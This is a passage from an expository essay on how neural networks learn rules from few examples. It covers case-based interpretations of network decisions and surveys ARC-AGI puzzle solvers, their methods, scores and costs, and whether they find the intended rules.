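The contributions add up to −0.5, so the decision is to refuse. Approving the loan in the third case worked out well, but that case counts against approving the new one because its weight is negative. In case-based decision theory, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1995, a weight represents a past case's relevance and can't be negative. Yan and colleagues therefore read the weights as relevance only when none is negative.

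The first test of the method used an artificial task in which a case-based rule generated the answers. The method's estimates of how much each training case contributed had a correlation of 0.60 with the true contributions, while three other ways of tracing a decision back to training cases scored about zero. The method did less well on a task based on real data, bidding in an electricity market. All 250 inputs checked had some negative weights, so the weights could not be read as the relevance of each case for any of them.

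The fitted formula mostly chose the same action as the network. Yan and colleagues proved that the two must agree whenever the best fitted score exceeds the second-best by more than twice the largest gap between fitted and network scores. This condition held for 95.5 per cent of inputs in the bidding task, 91.9 per cent in a task about people's incomes and 79.9 per cent in one about credit card defaults. But choosing the same action is weak evidence that two models do so for the same reason. In the bidding task, the network and an explicit case-based model chose the same action 95.9 per cent of the time, although their scores for one of the three actions had a correlation of only 0.11.

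A more basic problem with reading the result as evidence of stored cases is that any least-squares fit can be rewritten as a weighted sum over the data, whatever the network has learned. A network might reduce the sixteen ABA sentences to one feature, "the first and third syllables match", with the value 1 for each sentence. The formula would then give every sentence a weight of 1/16 for any new ABA sentence, although the feature keeps no trace of which syllables the sentences contained. The decomposition therefore fits a network that has extracted a schema just as well as one that remembers examples. Calculating the weights also requires the training cases, so the method can help someone check which data support a decision, but it doesn't give the network a way to look up an earlier case.

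### Patterns or facts?

In one demonstration, Gkanatsios and colleagues divided a stored object by hand in a way that matched none of the labelling schemes in the training data, and the network divided a new object to match. The stored case showed how finely to divide the object, which the network could not have learned in training.

The network's ability to apply stored cases to new kinds of object depended on varied training. A version trained only on chairs scored 33.8 on the new kinds, using five stored examples and fixed weights. The version trained on all twelve kinds scored 52.0 with the same number of stored examples. This fits the earlier evidence on data diversity.

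The same is true of Memento, where a pretrained language model does all the adapting. The memory mainly supplies relevant facts, and the network finds the pattern using mechanisms it already has, such as the attention heads that extract a rule from examples in a prompt. Distilled lessons are a partial exception because they store a pattern, but the system still has to extract that pattern first.

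The strongest evidence here for premise 4 is that explicit matching gave Analogical Networks an 11-point advantage from a single example. Learning to match still took thousands of training objects and practice with known correspondences. A case memory can therefore reduce the number of examples needed for a new task if the network has already learned how to compare such cases, but storing more cases will not teach it to compare them.

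## Which methods learn a grid-puzzle rule from a few examples?

Most of the systems described so far ran on tasks their designers had chosen, so they are hard to rank against one another. The closest thing to a common test is ARC-AGI, a collection of grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, typically three, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must then apply the rule to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours, which computer programs usually receive as the digits 0 to 9. An answer counts only if every cell is right, but the solver gets two attempts.

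An invented puzzle with a single row per grid, and 0 for an empty cell, is enough to show the difficulty:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 3 0 0 | 3 3 3 |
| Example 2 | 0 5 0 | 0 5 5 |
| Test | 7 0 0 0 | ? |

A solver might consider these four rules:

| Rule | Example 1 | Example 2 | Answer to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the whole row with the colour | right | wrong | |
| Copy the colour into the next cell on the right | wrong | right | |
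| Copy it into the next two cells on the right | right | right | 7 7 7 0 |
| Copy it into every cell on the right | right | right | 7 7 7 7 |

The last two rules fit both examples and give different answers only on the test, so the choice between them depends on the solver's inductive bias. Chollet designed the puzzles to need only the basic knowledge, such as of objects and counting, that children have by about age four. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old puzzles should not be enough to solve a new one.

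ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the format but has harder puzzles that often combine several rules. People can still solve them. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two to ten untrained people tried each puzzle and at least two solved it.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, has two hidden sets of 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles each. It uses the semi-private set to test commercial models and to run the leaderboard during its yearly contest. Some of those puzzles may have leaked, because companies' servers have processed them. ARC Prize uses the private set to determine the contest's final results. Anyone can study the 120 public evaluation puzzles. Scores on different sets are not directly comparable.

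### From 3 to 91 per cent

In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored about 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to the paper that introduced the puzzles. The table shows some of the best results since then. The 2025 figures come from ARC Prize (2025), the February result from *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), and the contest results of 4 December 2026 from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

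| Date | System | Puzzles | Score (%) | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | NVARC, the contest winner | Private | 24.03 | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Semi-private | 37.6 | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with a revision loop | Semi-private | 54 | about $30 |
| February 2026 | *Modality-Driven Search* | Semi-private | 72.9 | $38.99 |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, the contest winner | Private | 91.25 | within the contest's limits |

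Four teams passed 85 per cent in the 2026 contest. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first. Commercial models have done about as well. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted.

The contest results are the more striking of the two because of the limits on computing. A contest program runs on four graphics processors and has 12 hours for all 240 hidden puzzles, an average of three minutes each (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026, *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*). It has no internet access, so it cannot call a commercial model.

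### Training again on each puzzle

Test-time training produced the top scores in both the 2024 and 2025 contests. Details vary, but *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) and Nguyen and Trinh describe roughly this cycle:

1. Before the contest, the developers train a network on many other puzzles.
2. For each new puzzle, the program makes practice problems from the examples. It hides one output and has the network predict it from the remaining pairs. In the invented puzzle, the network would see 0 5 0 become 0 5 5 and have to work out what 3 0 0 becomes.
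3. The program multiplies these problems by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the whole puzzle. A quarter turn clockwise changes "copy to the right" into "copy downwards", but the result is still a valid puzzle.
4. Training on the practice problems adjusts the weights.
5. The network answers the test in several orientations and colourings. The program turns the answers back and combines them.
6. The weights return to their values from step 1 before the next puzzle.

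Step 3 supplies most of the practice material. A grid can have eight orientations, and there are 9! = 362,880 ways to rearrange the nine colours other than black, so a single pair has up to 2.9 million versions. These versions add no information about which rule is right, but training on them gives the network a useful bias towards treating the particular colours and the orientation as irrelevant.

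NVARC, the 2025 winner, used a pretrained language model with at most 4 billion weights. The team had also trained it on 3.26 million samples of artificial puzzles and their variants, so it wasn't learning from a new puzzle's three examples alone. According to NVIDIA, the team did the complex reasoning beforehand, using larger models to help generate the puzzles. During the contest, the small model only had to recognise patterns and adapt to them.

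More artificial puzzles do not always help. Nguyen and Trinh continued training a later version of NVARC on 1,920 real puzzles, which raised its average score on the semi-private set from 28.96 to 31.72 per cent. They also built 95,993 artificial puzzles from 12,000 different rules and checked that simple shortcuts could not solve them. None of the networks trained on artificial puzzles beat the one trained only on real ones.

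One reason may be that the artificial puzzles looked different from the evaluation puzzles. The output had the same shape as the input in 10 per cent of the artificial pairs, compared with 70 per cent in the public evaluation set. A wide variety of rules was not enough here, although varied training data helped the small transformers in earlier experiments to use relations. In those experiments, the test puzzles came from the same source as the training puzzles.

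### Small networks trained from scratch

Other researchers use no pretrained model at all. The best known of these networks is the Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, which has 7 million weights. It starts with a rough answer y to the puzzle x and some working notes z, both in the form of numbers, and improves them in turn:

z ← f(x, y, z), repeated n times

y ← f(y, z)

It goes through these two steps up to 16 times. Each round lets it correct mistakes in its previous answer, so a small network can carry out a long calculation.

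CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 weights and trains only on the puzzle it has to solve. It starts with random weights and spends about 20 minutes on a single graphics card searching for the shortest description of the puzzle. A description includes both the information the network needs to reproduce the grids and the corrections for its errors. In the invented puzzle, the rule that colours spread to the right is shorter than a list of every coloured cell, and it also applies to the test.

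Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that trained for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The whole run cost 67 cents. The network trained on all the public puzzles, including the examples from the test puzzles but not the test answers. Each puzzle had its own list of trainable numbers, so the network could share what it learned between puzzles and still tell them apart.

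The table gives the percentage of evaluation puzzles each network solved, with figures for an improved TRM from *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026).

| Network | Trained on | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | One puzzle | 20 | 4 |
| Vakde's transformer | ARC puzzles | 44 | 7 |
| TRM | ARC and similar puzzles | 45 | 8 |
| Simpler TRM | ARC and similar puzzles | 50.0 | 8.3 |

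CompressARC is the most direct counterexample to the claim that a network cannot learn a rule from a handful of examples without other data. It learns the rule for one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle in five. Its design treats rotated and recoloured grids alike, which gives it a strong bias, like that of the Sudoku network that treated all digits alike. It also makes very many passes over its few examples. Its score is low, but it shows that premise 3, that networks need many examples, does not hold for every network.

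Scores on ARC-AGI-2 were much lower until recently. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69 per cent in 2026 on the contest's public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private puzzles. NVARC averages about 29 per cent on the same puzzles with a pretrained model more than fifty times as large.

Small networks do less well on puzzles from other sources. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". TRM solved 7 per cent of the test grids and VARC, a small image network, solved 18 per cent, although both had trained on puzzles from the same generator. Qwen3.5-27B, an open language model, solved 63 per cent. VARC beat some much larger language models, including the older Qwen3-32B, which solved 11 per cent.

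### Writing, running and revising rules

A language model can also propose rules, and another model call can test each one by applying it to the examples and comparing the results with the known outputs. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman had the model Grok 4 write 30 candidate rules in English for each puzzle. If no rule reproduced all the known outputs, Grok 4 revised each of the best five separately. If that failed too, it received the best five together and wrote five more, for a maximum of 40 rules.

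In the invented puzzle, a model might first try the rule "copy the colour into the next cell". This turns 3 0 0 into 3 3 0 instead of 3 3 3, and the model can use that mismatch to correct the rule. The model therefore uses the examples both to come up with rules and to test them.

Berman's system scored 79.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026). A similar system by Eric Pang wrote its rules in Python and built up a library of useful programs. The library is a kind of case memory, since later puzzles can reuse solutions to earlier ones. Pang's system scored 77.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 26.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, at an estimated $2.56 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

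Revision can be expensive. Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 per cent, but the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. In the contest, which allows no such spending, Nguyen and Trinh used an open model, Qwen3.8-27B. They let it reason to an answer, then had it write a Python program, which they checked on the examples. This and better use of the available time raised the model's score from 26.81 to 44.03 per cent. Extra training on its own correct solutions contributed only a small part of the gain.

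Nguyen and Trinh's larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, scored 56.67 per cent. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, started from the same base model and reached 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard under the same limits on time and hardware. In Frieder's system, several agents write and test programs separately, and another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder also compressed the model to fit the hardware and trained it further by reinforcement learning, and attributes the score to the combined effect of many such choices. The 30-point gap between the two systems supports this, since both started from the same model.

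A program that reproduces every example can still fail the test, as the third rule for the invented puzzle does. Nguyen and Trinh found that programs that fit all the examples are usually right, and they use them as a second answer. But checking programs against the examples doesn't distinguish between two rules that both fit, so the model's inductive bias still matters.

The same loop works when the solver has to find its own examples. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions or stated goal, and it scores solvers by how few actions they need compared with people. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score on the semi-private games rose from 0.51 per cent in March to 7.78 per cent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent when it could keep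 only its own notes from one step to the next, and 99.9 per cent when it could also keep its earlier reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules in a shorthand it had invented. Zeng and colleagues explicitly have models write the rules as a program and check its predictions against what happens in the game.

### Search without a neural network

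Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, wanted to see how far a program could get without a neural network. Their program, AlexNot, builds many small programs, keeps the better ones and changes them again, much as evolution does. Hand-written pattern detectors suggest promising changes. Like CompressARC, AlexNot looks for the shortest description of the examples, counting both the length of a program and its errors. This could decide between the last two rules in the invented puzzle. Neither makes an error, but "every cell" has a shorter description because it doesn't need to specify a number, as "the next two cells" does.

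AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation puzzles (13.33 per cent). It needed 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle, which costs $0.000035, less than 1/5,000 of what the 2025 contest winner cost. It learned nothing from data beforehand, but its designers built knowledge about grids into its detectors. Structure-mapping programs also depend on knowledge supplied by their designers.

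AlexNot gets through all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes, so Case and Danger could combine it with NVARC. The combination scored 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard, and they conclude that neural and symbolic methods work better together than alone. The evidence for this is weak. In Nguyen and Trinh's tests, NVARC alone averaged 28.96 per cent, and repeated runs of the same set-up had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. The difference of 2.6 points is about three puzzles, so it could easily be luck.

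### Do the solvers compare the examples?

Every ARC puzzle has the form of an analogy. The invented puzzle, for example, has the form "3 0 0 is to 3 3 3 as 7 0 0 0 is to what?" All the solvers therefore complete analogies in a loose sense, but none is built around lining up one example with another, as SME is, or merging several examples into a schema, as SAGE is.

Program search also finds a schema, but by guessing rules and rejecting those that don't reproduce all the examples, instead of by merging the examples. A rule that reproduces them all must capture something they share. For example, "copy the colour into every cell on the right" leaves out the particular colours, just as "X Y X" leaves out the syllables.

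A language model may still compare the examples when it makes its guesses. All the examples are in its prompt, and attention heads in Llama3-70B extract a shared rule from syllable-like examples by comparing them there. Nobody has shown that such heads produce the guesses in ARC puzzles. The results support premise 1, that learning from a few examples means finding what they share. They give little support to premise 4, because the systems did well without a separate mechanism for analogy.

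Prior knowledge explains part of the success. ARC Prize concluded in 2025 that AI systems could reliably automate a task if the model's training covered the relevant knowledge and the task's answers could be checked. Answers to ARC puzzles can be checked, because a solver can test any rule on the examples. As evidence that training covered the relevant knowledge, ARC Prize pointed to a solution by Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only digits and did not mention ARC or colours, yet the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours that ARC uses.

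This shows that the model had trained on ARC material, which has been public since 2019, but not that it had seen the puzzle in question. ARC Prize could not tell how much the exposure helped, and worries that a model can learn the kinds of rules the designers like, which helps with hidden puzzles by the same designers. Keeping the 2026 contest's puzzles private does not rule this out. But two systems with the same base model scored 30 points apart, so knowledge from pretraining is not enough by itself.

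### Did the models find the intended rule?

A right answer does not prove that the solver found the rule the puzzle's designers intended. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking three models for both the rule and the answer on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles. When the grids were given as digits, o3 got 77 per cent of the answers right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 66 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 60 per cent. People, who saw the grids as pictures, got 73 per cent.

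In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fits the examples but gives the wrong answer on the test. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the rarest digits and return the second smallest, and its answer was right.

Beger and colleagues found that the best models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did. Part of the difference may come from the format, because the models were given digits, whose order is an extra pattern they could use and that people looking at coloured pictures could not see. The comparison also slightly favours people, because the researchers collected people's rules only for puzzles those people had solved.

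When the models received pictures, by contrast, o3 without tools got only 6 per cent of the answers right, but many of the models' rules were the intended ones. They had evidently found these rules but failed to apply them, often because they misjudged the size of the grid. Scores on the answers alone can therefore make a model look better or worse at finding rules than it is.

These were models from 2025, but newer ones show a similar unevenness. *PotARCin* (2026) adds five further tests of each rule, from defining it to inverting it. Claude Opus 4.6, at a low reasoning setting, produced the right output for 88 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles but passed all five further tests for only 38 per cent. Some drop is to be expected when a model has to pass five tests. It would have passed them all for 30 per cent of the puzzles if its successes on the five had been unrelated, and for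 close to 67 per cent, its score on the hardest test, if it had understood each rule either completely or not at all. The actual figure was much closer to 30 per cent than to 67.

Mondorf and colleagues tested consistency more simply, with ten test grids for every rule. Their best language model solved 63 per cent of single grids but got all ten right for fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. If its successes on different grids had been independent, that figure would have been about 1 per cent, so the model did find a dependable rule for some puzzles, though differences in difficulty between puzzles would also raise the figure. It did worst on counting, with 33 per cent of grids right, and on "same or different", with 36 per cent, compared with 83 per cent on finding a centre. Image networks also had trouble learning "same or different" from scratch.

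They also looked at the models' internal representations of the puzzles. Puzzles that call for the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, had similar representations even when their rules and scenes were very different. Puzzles about the same concept, such as "inside and outside", grouped together much less clearly. The models seem to have abstractions that apply across puzzles, but these are more about what to do to an object than about how objects relate to one another.
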